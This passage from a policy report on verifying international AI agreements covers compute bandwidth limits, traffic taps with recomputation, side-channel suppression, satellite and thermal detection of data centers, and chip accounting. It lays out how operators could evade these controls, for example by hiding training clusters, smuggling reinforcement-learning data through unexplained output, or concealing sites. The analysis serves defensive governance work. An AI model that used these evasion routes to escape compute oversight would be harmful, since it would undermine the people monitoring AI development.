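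Bandwidth limits are more effective against larger models. A full update for a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, is one terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. The next table extends this calculation to other limits and to compressed updates, assuming that a training step takes ten seconds and that the chips do not compute while sending.

| Limit per group of chips | Time to send a full update | Time with Covenant-72B's compression | Slowdown, exchange every 30 steps | Slowdown, exchange every 500 steps |
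|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 4 minutes | 1.7 times | 1.04 times |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 7.6 hours | 92 times | 6.5 times |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 3.2 days | 900 times | 56 times |

These slowdowns are rough estimates. They leave out the time needed to receive the other groups' updates, and the last column assumes that a trillion-parameter model could go 500 steps between heavily compressed exchanges without losing quality, which nobody has shown. But an evader who kept computing during the exchanges would lose less time. A limit that seems strict for ordinary training may do little to slow the newer methods.

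How low the limit can go depends on what customers use the chips for. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates from Google's published figures that a rack with the power of about 100 H100s takes in roughly 20 kilobytes of text per second, so a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would be enough for text. Images need much more, so Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* recommends 125 megabytes per second for a rack of 72 chips. It also recommends limiting each rack's memory to what it needs to serve models of a permitted size, and sending every request to a randomly chosen rack so that one rack cannot reliably pass intermediate results to another.

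Lucid Computing, a company that develops such systems, estimates that covert training of a 60-trillion-parameter model would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. Most of the protection comes from the model's size, because in training it would fill the memory of at least 36 racks. A smaller model avoids this problem by fitting in one rack. At the 8 bytes per parameter that Lucid Computing assumes, a rack's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory could hold a model in training with about 1.7 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. The company has not yet built the system, and it used an AI research tool to produce the estimates.

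### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

A bandwidth limit takes no account of what the data contain. The main alternative is to tap the cables and later run a sample of the recorded work again. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out the procedure:

1. A tap on the cable computes hashes of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Only the hashes go to the monitor.
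2. The operator keeps the data and a log of what they were, such as a customer's question and the model's answer.
3. The monitor later picks some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed checking facility at the site.
4. Computers in the facility confirm that the data match the hashes, run the declared model on the question again, and compare the result with the recorded answer.
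5. They also check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an agreed list. The monitor learns little more than whether the sample passed.

The operator cannot rewrite the records after learning which ones the monitor has picked, because the monitor already has the hashes. If data are missing or do not match their hash, that counts as a failure by the operator. If recomputation gives a different result from the recorded one, the cause may be a false log or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

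Neither side wants to rely on a tap that the other built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a tap in which processors from both sides check each other's hashes.

The machine that recomputes the answers is harder to agree on, because both sides have to trust it. A machine supplied by the monitor might leak the model or the customers' data, and one supplied by the operator might approve everything. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with devices that measure secret warheads. According to the system overview, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

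The overview's solution is to use at least three machines from different suppliers, so that each side trusts one and a third party trusts another. All the machines receive the same data inside the sealed facility, and no result leaves unless their results match. For the heavy arithmetic, the monitor can even use an AI chip it does not trust, as long as it withholds the recorded answer so that the chip can pass only by doing the calculation. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests simpler arrangements, in which one side recomputes the answers inside an enclosure that the other side controls.

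Recomputation also has to be very precise. AI chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different word in the answer. If the monitor tolerates such differences, an evader can hide data in them. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes leave about 1% of output traffic open to hidden data. The system overview argues that operators can remove nearly all of the uncertainty by recording the type of chip, the software, how the model is divided among chips, and how many requests the chips process together. Its evidence includes exact recomputation of a 4-billion-parameter model.

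A critic in the online discussion of the overview accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by the previous one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests rerunning random segments of declared training, but warns that an operator might fabricate records that pass this test. Taps are also harder to install for training, because the monitor has to cover much faster internal links or treat the whole cluster as one unit. The methods are therefore closest to being usable at sites that declare only inference.

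### How small a sample is enough

The monitor does not need to recompute much. Suppose it checks each task with probability p. One false task escapes with probability 1 − p, so if the choices are independent, the probability that k false tasks all escape is

E = (1 − p)^k

When p is small, the chance of escape is close to e^(−pk), so it falls to about 50% when k reaches 0.7/p and about 5% when k reaches 3/p.

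The system overview considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If the monitor checks about 11,000 requests a day, p, the share checked, is roughly 1 in 1.6 million. An operator who falsifies 1.1 million requests has an even chance of escaping detection, and one who falsifies 4.8 million has a 5% chance. Spreading the falsified requests over a year does not improve these odds if the monitor keeps checking the same share. But just 13 of the chips handle 1.1 million requests in a day. In that time, 13 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a report.

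Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. A proof would show the monitor that a particular model produced the recorded answer, without revealing the model's parameters to the monitor or its machines. Proofs take a lot of computing. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But at that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, could produce proofs for the 11,000 daily checks. The overview estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger.

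Rounding is again the main technical obstacle, because the proofs work with whole numbers and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive method that relies on statistical properties of the computation. It also describes how to settle a dispute between two servers, if at least one is honest, in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the model's size. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs could also cover training.

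The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false task and never fails an honest one. If one honest task in 1,000 failed for technical reasons, the monitor in the example would see 11 failures every day, so one more would prove nothing. The critic of the system overview pointed out that an evader could keep its failures few enough to blend in with these, while the monitor got used to false alarms and learned to ignore anomalies. Operators and monitors would need a long trial period to learn how often honest work fails the check.

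The formula also counts tasks regardless of their size, so an operator who could pass off a month of training as one task would almost certainly escape detection.

### Keeping each task too small for training

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a way to close this gap. It calls a workload compartmentalized if the operator can divide it into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. The model and its code are fixed in advance and do not count as input. For every task the monitor samples, the operator must show that the fixed model produces the recorded output from the recorded input within the limits.

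Inference passes this test easily. Even a very long question of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes, and the answer depends only on the question and the fixed model. A training run as a whole fails because the model it produces depends on trillions of tokens and an enormous amount of computing. An evader might try to present each training step as a separate task, but each step starts from the state left by the previous one. That state would count as input because it is not part of the fixed model. At the 14 to 16 bytes per parameter in Rahman's scenarios, it is about 15 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, some seven million times larger than the long question.

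The method is attractive because the monitor does not have to read the operator's code and decide whether it is a training program. The operator could even do the recomputation on its own machines, if the monitor can confirm the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computing. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass their test during a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to pass it.

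### Generating training data on monitored chips

Reinforcement learning is the most serious problem for all these methods because most of the work is inference, in which the model attempts many tasks before the developer can update it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could generate these attempts on the monitored chips, perhaps 95% of the total, and calculate the updates on a hidden cluster with the other 5%.

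The developer would have to get each new version of the model past the monitor to the monitored chips, and get the attempts back out to the hidden cluster even though recomputation with the declared model would not reproduce them. The essay considers both transfers feasible with current prototypes. A small model of 3 gigabytes takes about eight hours to upload at 100 kilobytes per second, and the essay cites evidence that reinforcement learning can cope with such delays. The attempts could fit in the 1% of output that recomputation leaves unexplained if the developer sends only the most useful ones.

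That last step is less certain than the essay suggests. The essay also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning began to work less well when the developer kept only one attempt in 16, or about 6%. Sending only 1% is a much deeper cut, so the scheme might still work, but probably not at full efficiency.

The essay proposes three defenses and judges that any one of them would make training impractical with current algorithms.

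| Defense | Required performance | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Account for the site's computing or memory | Declared work explains more than 95% | With power readings, 5.9% of capacity could still be hidden under conditions that no monitor can yet meet |
| Wipe the chips' memory | Every few minutes | About 43 minutes per wipe, or 24 hours with disks |
| Recompute outputs | Less than 0.01% unexplained | About 1% unexplained |

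To account for a site's computing, the monitor reruns declared requests, measures how much computing they use, and compares the total with the site's capacity. If almost no capacity is left over, the chips cannot also have been generating attempts for a secret model. Kimpson and colleagues, whose 5.9% figure appears in the table, note that rerunning the work adds some error because the monitor's machines differ from the operator's in firmware and cooling. Memory may be easier to measure. The monitor could apply the random-data test of Monfared and colleagues to any memory the declared work leaves free.

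Wiping the memory deletes any secret model the developer has uploaded. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a machine with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 24 hours to wipe, mainly because disks are slow, or 43 minutes without the disks, which is still too long to repeat every few minutes. A 43-minute wipe every eight hours would take up 9% of the machine's time and would be just frequent enough to interrupt the upload of a 3-gigabyte model. The essay recommends much shorter intervals because a developer might split the model into smaller parts that upload faster. However, it notes that nobody is known to have split a near-frontier model into the 20,000 tiny parts that would fit between wipes one minute apart.

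Recomputation would have to become about 100 times stricter. A 4-billion-parameter model has been recomputed exactly, which suggests this is possible, but a commercial site runs much larger models on thousands of chips. At 0.01%, the developer could send back only one attempt in 10,000, far fewer than in any published experiment the essay's author had seen.

The essay first called it an open question whether anyone could build these defenses quickly. In a later note, its author wrote that recomputation and memory checks would probably work and that some prototypes would probably follow within months.

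Even perfect recomputation does not stop an operator from running a permitted model, keeping its answers, and using them to train a different model on hidden chips. The answers are genuine, so every check succeeds. The operator's gain depends on the quality of the permitted model and the size of the hidden cluster, neither of which the taps can control. Compartmentalization does not prevent this either, because an answer that will later be used as training data looks like any other answer.

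Better algorithms could also weaken the defenses. The essay's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around them, but perhaps much less if AI systems do the research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules, because models can gain abilities from extra computation during inference. Under a treaty that limits only training, an operator could improve a model this way openly.

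### Leaks around the taps

A tap monitors only the cable it is attached to, so an operator might try to move data by another physical route, known as a side channel. Computers emit radio waves and sound, and their power use changes slightly as they run. Any of these can carry information. The operator might also hide extra equipment in the servers.

Blocking such leaks completely would be very expensive, so MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how much leakage a monitor could tolerate. It estimates that shielding, artificial noise, sensors and surprise inspections could reduce the leakage to a few kilobits per second, using equipment that costs less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to transfer. The estimate comes from three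 weeks of research and assumes that guards and cameras already protect the site. Nobody has yet tested the full set of defenses on a working data center.

So low a leak rate would hinder the transfer of text much less. Five kilobits per second can carry about 27 million tokens a day, at 2 bytes per token, and many groups of chips at a large site might each leak this much. The defenses would therefore be better at blocking incoming versions of a model than outgoing results of reinforcement learning. The checking facility needs stricter protection because it handles the operator's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. However, it may consist of only three racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data center.

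### What exists so far

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. If fully developed, each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the system would still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Current features are probably not secure enough |
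| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings, combined with recomputation | Readings are imprecise, and the analysis needs trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie successfully |
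| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Only the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Security features in chips are especially hard to fix after the chips leave the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but precise results might require one device per chip.

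Engineers have since built several of the missing parts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups have prototyped physical taps, and that one of them, the engineering firm Amodo Design, has also used separate network processors to limit the bandwidth of individual trays of chips. That would remove the most obvious weakness of a limiter that runs on the operator's own computers, if the monitor can trust the processors. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* measures how fast different kinds of hardware can compute the hashes. Lucid Computing plans to let testers attack its system at a partner's cluster.

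Nobody appears to have combined taps, a sealed checking facility and recomputation in a commercial data center, or let a hostile team try to defeat the combination. The system overview's open questions include what the traffic in and out of an AI data center consists of and whether operators could explain all of it. Remote logins, file transfers and maintenance use the same cables as customers' requests, and an evader could disguise traffic as any of these that the monitor had to let pass unchecked.

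An operator's inference log, like a state's voluntary report of a large mine blast, is of little use unless someone can check it. The monitor can check the log independently with a traffic tap and recomputation, much as it could check a mine's blasting record with a nearby seismometer. But a seismometer also detects undeclared explosions, whereas a tap only provides evidence about the data center where it is installed.

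## What power use, heat and buildings reveal from outside

To find an undeclared data center, a monitor has to look for its buildings, power supply and heat. Heat is the hardest of these to avoid, because nearly all the electricity a data center draws becomes heat. An evader cannot eliminate this heat, but can spread it over a wider area or pipe it into a river.

### How much heat there is to hide

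*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the load of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. The chip accounts for 700 watts of that, and the server around it for the rest. Cooling and power conversion add to this load. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group tracks large AI data centers, calculates a site's peak demand by multiplying the load of its computing equipment, known as IT power, by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4, the factor used in this table, for most other operators.

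| H100s at the site | Peak demand | Comparable load |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | Fewer than 20 average American homes |
| 100 | 140 kW | A mid-size business with a lot of refrigeration |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | A large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | A paper mill, a chemical plant or a big university campus |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | About a sixth of the city of San Diego |

Even the last of these is small compared with the leading AI sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 with 946. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about a tenth as much power.

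The heat also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts of IT power for about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure for real H100s, so an evader who can only get less efficient chips has more heat to hide for the same amount of computing.

### What the buildings show

Construction is the easiest stage to see, because it changes a large area of land over many months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite photographs with official statements about two sites. At one of them, a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun. A free image from the day before, with pixels 10 meters wide, confirms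 this by showing the outline of the site and the start of a road.

A later announcement matched the images less well. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows bare ground where part of the building was planned. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August, unless Khazna meant something else by its statement. The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

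So a monitor can check the progress of a known site from orbit, but recognizing an unknown one is harder. An image of the same plot from May 2024, before the announcement, shows two fenced yards and some white storage units, which could have been the start of many kinds of construction.

Finished AI data centers are more distinctive than unfinished ones. Epoch AI distinguishes them from warehouses and factories by a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists says a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. But substations in China and the Emirates are often indoors, and so are many water-cooled chillers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium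 chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

The second case study concerns xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, Tennessee. Its permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but in spring 2025, photographs from a plane that campaigners had hired showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The analyst also estimated the capacity of a new substation at about 150 megawatts, because it was roughly the size of one whose capacity the local utility had published. This estimate matched the utility's own plans.

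This is good evidence that overhead images can expose a breach of a numerical limit at a site that, like Colossus, the public already knows about and is watching.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI turns pictures of cooling equipment into estimates of power. From the specifications of hundreds of products, its researchers worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

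IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Multiplying the result by 1.2 or 1.4 gives the whole site's power demand.

The researchers estimated the total capacity of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, at 210.5 megawatts, based on its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A permit lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that a flow of three gallons per minute carries away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to 212 megawatts.

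Few estimates are that accurate. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where another estimate was available for comparison, the cooling method gave between 77% and 118% of that value, but the researchers had adjusted the method using the same reference data, so it may be less accurate on new sites. For Colossus, it gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

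Checking a limit on compute also requires converting megawatts to chips. If the method gives 100 megawatts of IT power, the true value is probably between 71 and 140. At 1 to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site could hold from 34,000 to 140,000 of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised a similar objection in late 2024, that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The federation's analyst replies that broad estimates are still useful. That is fair for energy planning, but verifying a treaty with a sharp numerical limit would require learning the chip type from another source.

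### Heat, grid load and water

Thermal cameras can show whether a building is in use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the chips give off so much heat. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter resolution thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas. In the image, rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their heat, and active parts of the site look different from idle ones.

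The image also shows a limit of the method, because the site is a bitcoin mine, and its chips turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. SatVu advertised a near-real-time view, but the picture was at least two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* traces it to the HotSat-1 satellite, before that satellite's camera failed, and eoPortal's *Satellite Vu* reports that HotSat-1 stopped operating in December 2023.

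A replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes the satellite's first images, including one showing activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. None of the three sites in the release is a data center. No published thermal image appears to have led anyone to a data center whose location was unknown.

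Thermal cameras measure the temperature of surfaces rather than the total heat a site gives off. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a floor area of about 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100s. If all 14 megawatts left through a roof of that size, the heat flow would be 7,000 watts per square meter, seven times the intensity of strong midday sunlight. Spread over ten hectares, the same heat would be 140 watts per square meter, which is much harder to detect. Cooling towers also weaken the signal, because evaporation removes heat without making surfaces very hot.

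Evaporation takes water, however. Each liter carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 14 megawatts this way would take about 500 cubic meters a day, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every five days. A water utility would know about a customer of that size, but it would also serve factories and power plants that use as much. An evader can avoid this water use by cooling with air, but that requires more fans and raises the electricity bill.

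Utility records can reveal a large load that hardly varies between day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building. A search for such loads above 10 megawatts would still turn up smelters, chip factories, paper mills, hospitals and ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably too low. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Utility meters typically record use every 15 minutes or every hour, too seldom to detect the one-second rhythm of training that Kimpson and colleagues looked for. The monitor would also need the utility's cooperation to get the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests using spies as an alternative.

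| Source | What a monitor can make out | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Free satellite photographs (10 m) | Cleared land, large buildings | Any big construction project |
| Commercial satellite photographs (30–50 cm) | Substations and generators; at 30 cm, the fans on a chiller | Factories, hospitals, shopping centers |
| Photographs from aircraft (a few cm) | The same equipment in more detail and from the side | The same buildings |
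| Thermal satellite images (3.5 m) | Which parts of a site are hot | Bitcoin mines, heavy industry |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Smelters, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| Water records | Heavy use by cooling towers | Power plants, factories |

A monitor can order satellite photographs without asking anyone. Aircraft need permission to fly over the country, or have to do so secretly.

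### No one has run a blind test

The best test of these methods would be to have analysts look for data centers that were deliberately hidden or that they didn't already know about, then count how many they find and how many other buildings they mistake for data centers. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Two studies come closest.

Joshua Clymer built a classifier for satellite images in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. From this result, they estimate that the limit of satellite detection is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They note that the estimate comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The real limit could be well below 10 megawatts, because the sample included only four sites under that size and none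 between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit in that region. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, operators typically use air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets. A 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units can hold 100 H100s.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on free satellite images of infrastructure around the world. The best model's F1 score on data centers was 77.6%. F1 combines the share of data centers that the model recognized with the share of its "data center" answers that were right. Data centers were among the easiest of the ten classes, after airports and train stations. But every image was centered on a known piece of infrastructure, and the model only had to say which kind. The choices did not include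 warehouses or ordinary factories, the buildings most likely to cause false alarms in a real search. Nobody had tried to disguise the sites, either.

False alarms could easily overwhelm a search. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a cooling tower on a building of 2,000 square meters would be an anomaly, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have one. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and 3% of that is more than 170,000. Tower size would rule out most of them, since cooling 10 megawatts takes a tall array on the ground rather than a small unit on the roof, but the number that would remain is unknown.

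Money is less of an obstacle, at least for a government. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that rate, photographing all of China once would cost about $140 million, less than half the hardware cost of Rahman's third split-run scenario. Analysts would then have to examine the images and investigate anything suspicious.

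Epoch AI's catalog gives an idea of how much researchers can find from public sources. It covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 15% for the 2025 edition. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and usually learns of them from news, company announcements or databases before turning to satellite images, so the catalog's coverage is not a detection rate.

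### Moving the site out of view

A data center on remote land has fewer neighbors to notice it, but its construction is more conspicuous. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A remote site also needs roads and either a power line or its own power plant.

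If a site generates its own power, the utility has no record of its consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation relatively easy at any scale and note that US policy may make self-powered data centers normal. But the evader then has more heat to get rid of. A turbine that turns 35% of its fuel energy into electricity burns 40 megawatts of fuel to supply 14, and all 40 end up as heat. If the fuel is diesel, the turbine needs about 96,000 liters a day, or three tanker trucks. A gas pipeline would replace the trucks, but the supplier would have a record of the gas, and the exhaust stacks are visible from above, as at Colossus. Solar panels need no fuel, but they would cover more than a square kilometer, and the best model in the test by Guthrie and colleagues recognized solar farms almost as well as it recognized data centers.

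An underground hall hides the building and takes much less digging than a decoupled nuclear test. With a ceiling 5 meters high, the 2,000-square-meter hall for 10,000 H100s has a volume of 10,000 cubic meters, less than a sixth of the cavity needed to decouple a 1-kiloton explosion in salt, and an old mine or bunker might need no new digging. But the rock that muffles an explosion absorbs little of the hall's heat, because warmth penetrates only a meter or two in a month. Absorbing 14 megawatts for the 29 days of a 10^25 FLOP run would take roughly 40 hectares of tunnel wall warmed by 20 degrees Celsius. In practice the heat has to come up through vents or in water, where a thermal camera might detect it. Seismometers can also pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but only nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country,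 and they note that damping could defeat them.

An existing industrial site can hide most signals at once because it already has a large building, a substation, cooling equipment and a steady load. Adding 10,000 H100s to a 500-megawatt cryptocurrency mine would raise its demand by about 3%, and replacing some of the mining machines would avoid even that increase. Former factories are also suitable, and xAI built Colossus in one. Outside sensors are least effective at these sites, and the best evidence is likely to come from the plant's records. Suspicious signs would include a smelter that uses more electricity per ton of metal than its competitors, or a mine that earns fewer bitcoins than its power use implies. Workers on the site may also notice the change.

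An evader could also put extra chips in an undeclared room of a declared data center, where observers already expect the power use, heat and buildings they see from outside. Baker suggests using satellites to watch for undeclared construction and having inspectors check the building against its plans.

### Could a frontier-scale site stay hidden?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They expect covert sites to be hard to find and better methods of distributed training to let many data centers work as one. The Federation of American Scientists favors satellite monitoring but also doubts that images are much use for finding unknown sites, because even very large data centers may look too generic to an analyst who does not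 know where to look.

Epoch AI is more confident about detecting the largest sites. It thinks modern AI data centers produce so much heat that the cooling equipment almost always extends outside the building, and big sites also attract news coverage. It worries more about the many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten take a position between these. They think a monitor could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if operators did not try to hide them. They do not rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 could be concealed, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

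The disagreement is partly about what the monitor already knows. Epoch AI's successes mostly began with a lead, such as a company name or a county, in countries where the press reports on construction and local authorities publish permits. A state hiding a site would suppress those leads. A gigawatt campus would probably attract attention anyway, because it would use as much electricity as a city, and few other sites do. For sites of 10 to 100 megawatts, the doubters have the stronger case, because thousands of lawful factories use that much power. Suppliers could provide some of the missing leads. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, and that the manufacturers of these components keep records of where they go. They also recommend combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

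### What seismologists have that data center monitors lack

Data center monitoring has no counterpart to the IMS. Companies and individual states own the satellites, and national utilities keep the electricity records. Governments have not agreed on how small a site a monitor should be able to find, or with what probability. The National Research Council could estimate the smallest yield that a network would detect 90% of the time because seismologists had decades of recordings from explosions of known size. Catalogs of data centers consist almost entirely of sites that nobody tried to hide, so they provide little basis for estimating how often a monitor would find a hidden one.

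Time is a large advantage for a monitor of data centers, because a site gives off heat for as long as it runs and the building stays in place for years. If one image is ambiguous, the monitor can order another at night, in winter or from a different sensor. More images help only if something changes between them, because a chiller under a roof is hidden in every photograph. Once a site comes under suspicion, analysts can also check archived images from before the roof went on, in which the foundations may show where the rows of servers were to stand.

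The owner of a data center too small to find can also make up for its size by running it for longer, whereas a nuclear tester who stays below the seismic threshold gets only a small explosion. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably, can pass California's threshold for training compute within a year.

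## Chips missing from the records, and what they could train

An evader who can hide a building still has to fill it with chips, and only a few companies in the world make them. A monitor can therefore start at the factory and work outward. This method, chip accounting, compares the chips made and sold with those whose location and owner the monitor knows. At its simplest, it is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

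### From the factory to the register

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings partly because chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would restrict. A rack of AI chips has few uses besides AI, whereas a large hall with its own substation may hold almost anything. The supply chain is also narrow. As Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and a few others, such as Intel, Taiwan's TSMC and China's SMIC, manufacture them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China, so those two governments could account for most of it.

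Public searches for chip clusters somewhat support this preference. In early 2025, Epoch AI's catalog of clusters covered between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s, but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Open sources revealed least about China, the country an American monitor would most want to check.

Scher and Thiergart would first establish where every chip is at one moment, using declarations and inspections for existing chips and factory checks for new ones. Cameras or devices on the chips would then show whether any had left. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments keep the chip registers. Short of a treaty, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, require a notice for every export, re-export and change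 of owner.

The records are weakest for chips already sold, because manufacturers know their first customers but resellers may have passed the chips on several times since. An American monitor could demand Nvidia's sales records, but it would depend on the Chinese government for Huawei's. Small errors also matter because the total is so large. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1% of these were missing from the records, those 220,000 could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 13 days. An operator could also claim that missing chips had broken, so inspectors would need to see the broken ones.

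The gap shrinks as a share of the total if monitoring starts early. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips sold before monitoring began would make up a third of the stock after one year and a ninth after two. But their number stays the same, and they remain useful for years. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, developers have kept using each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

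### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A register is only accurate until someone moves a chip. To check from a distance, the monitor's server can send the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ ct / 2

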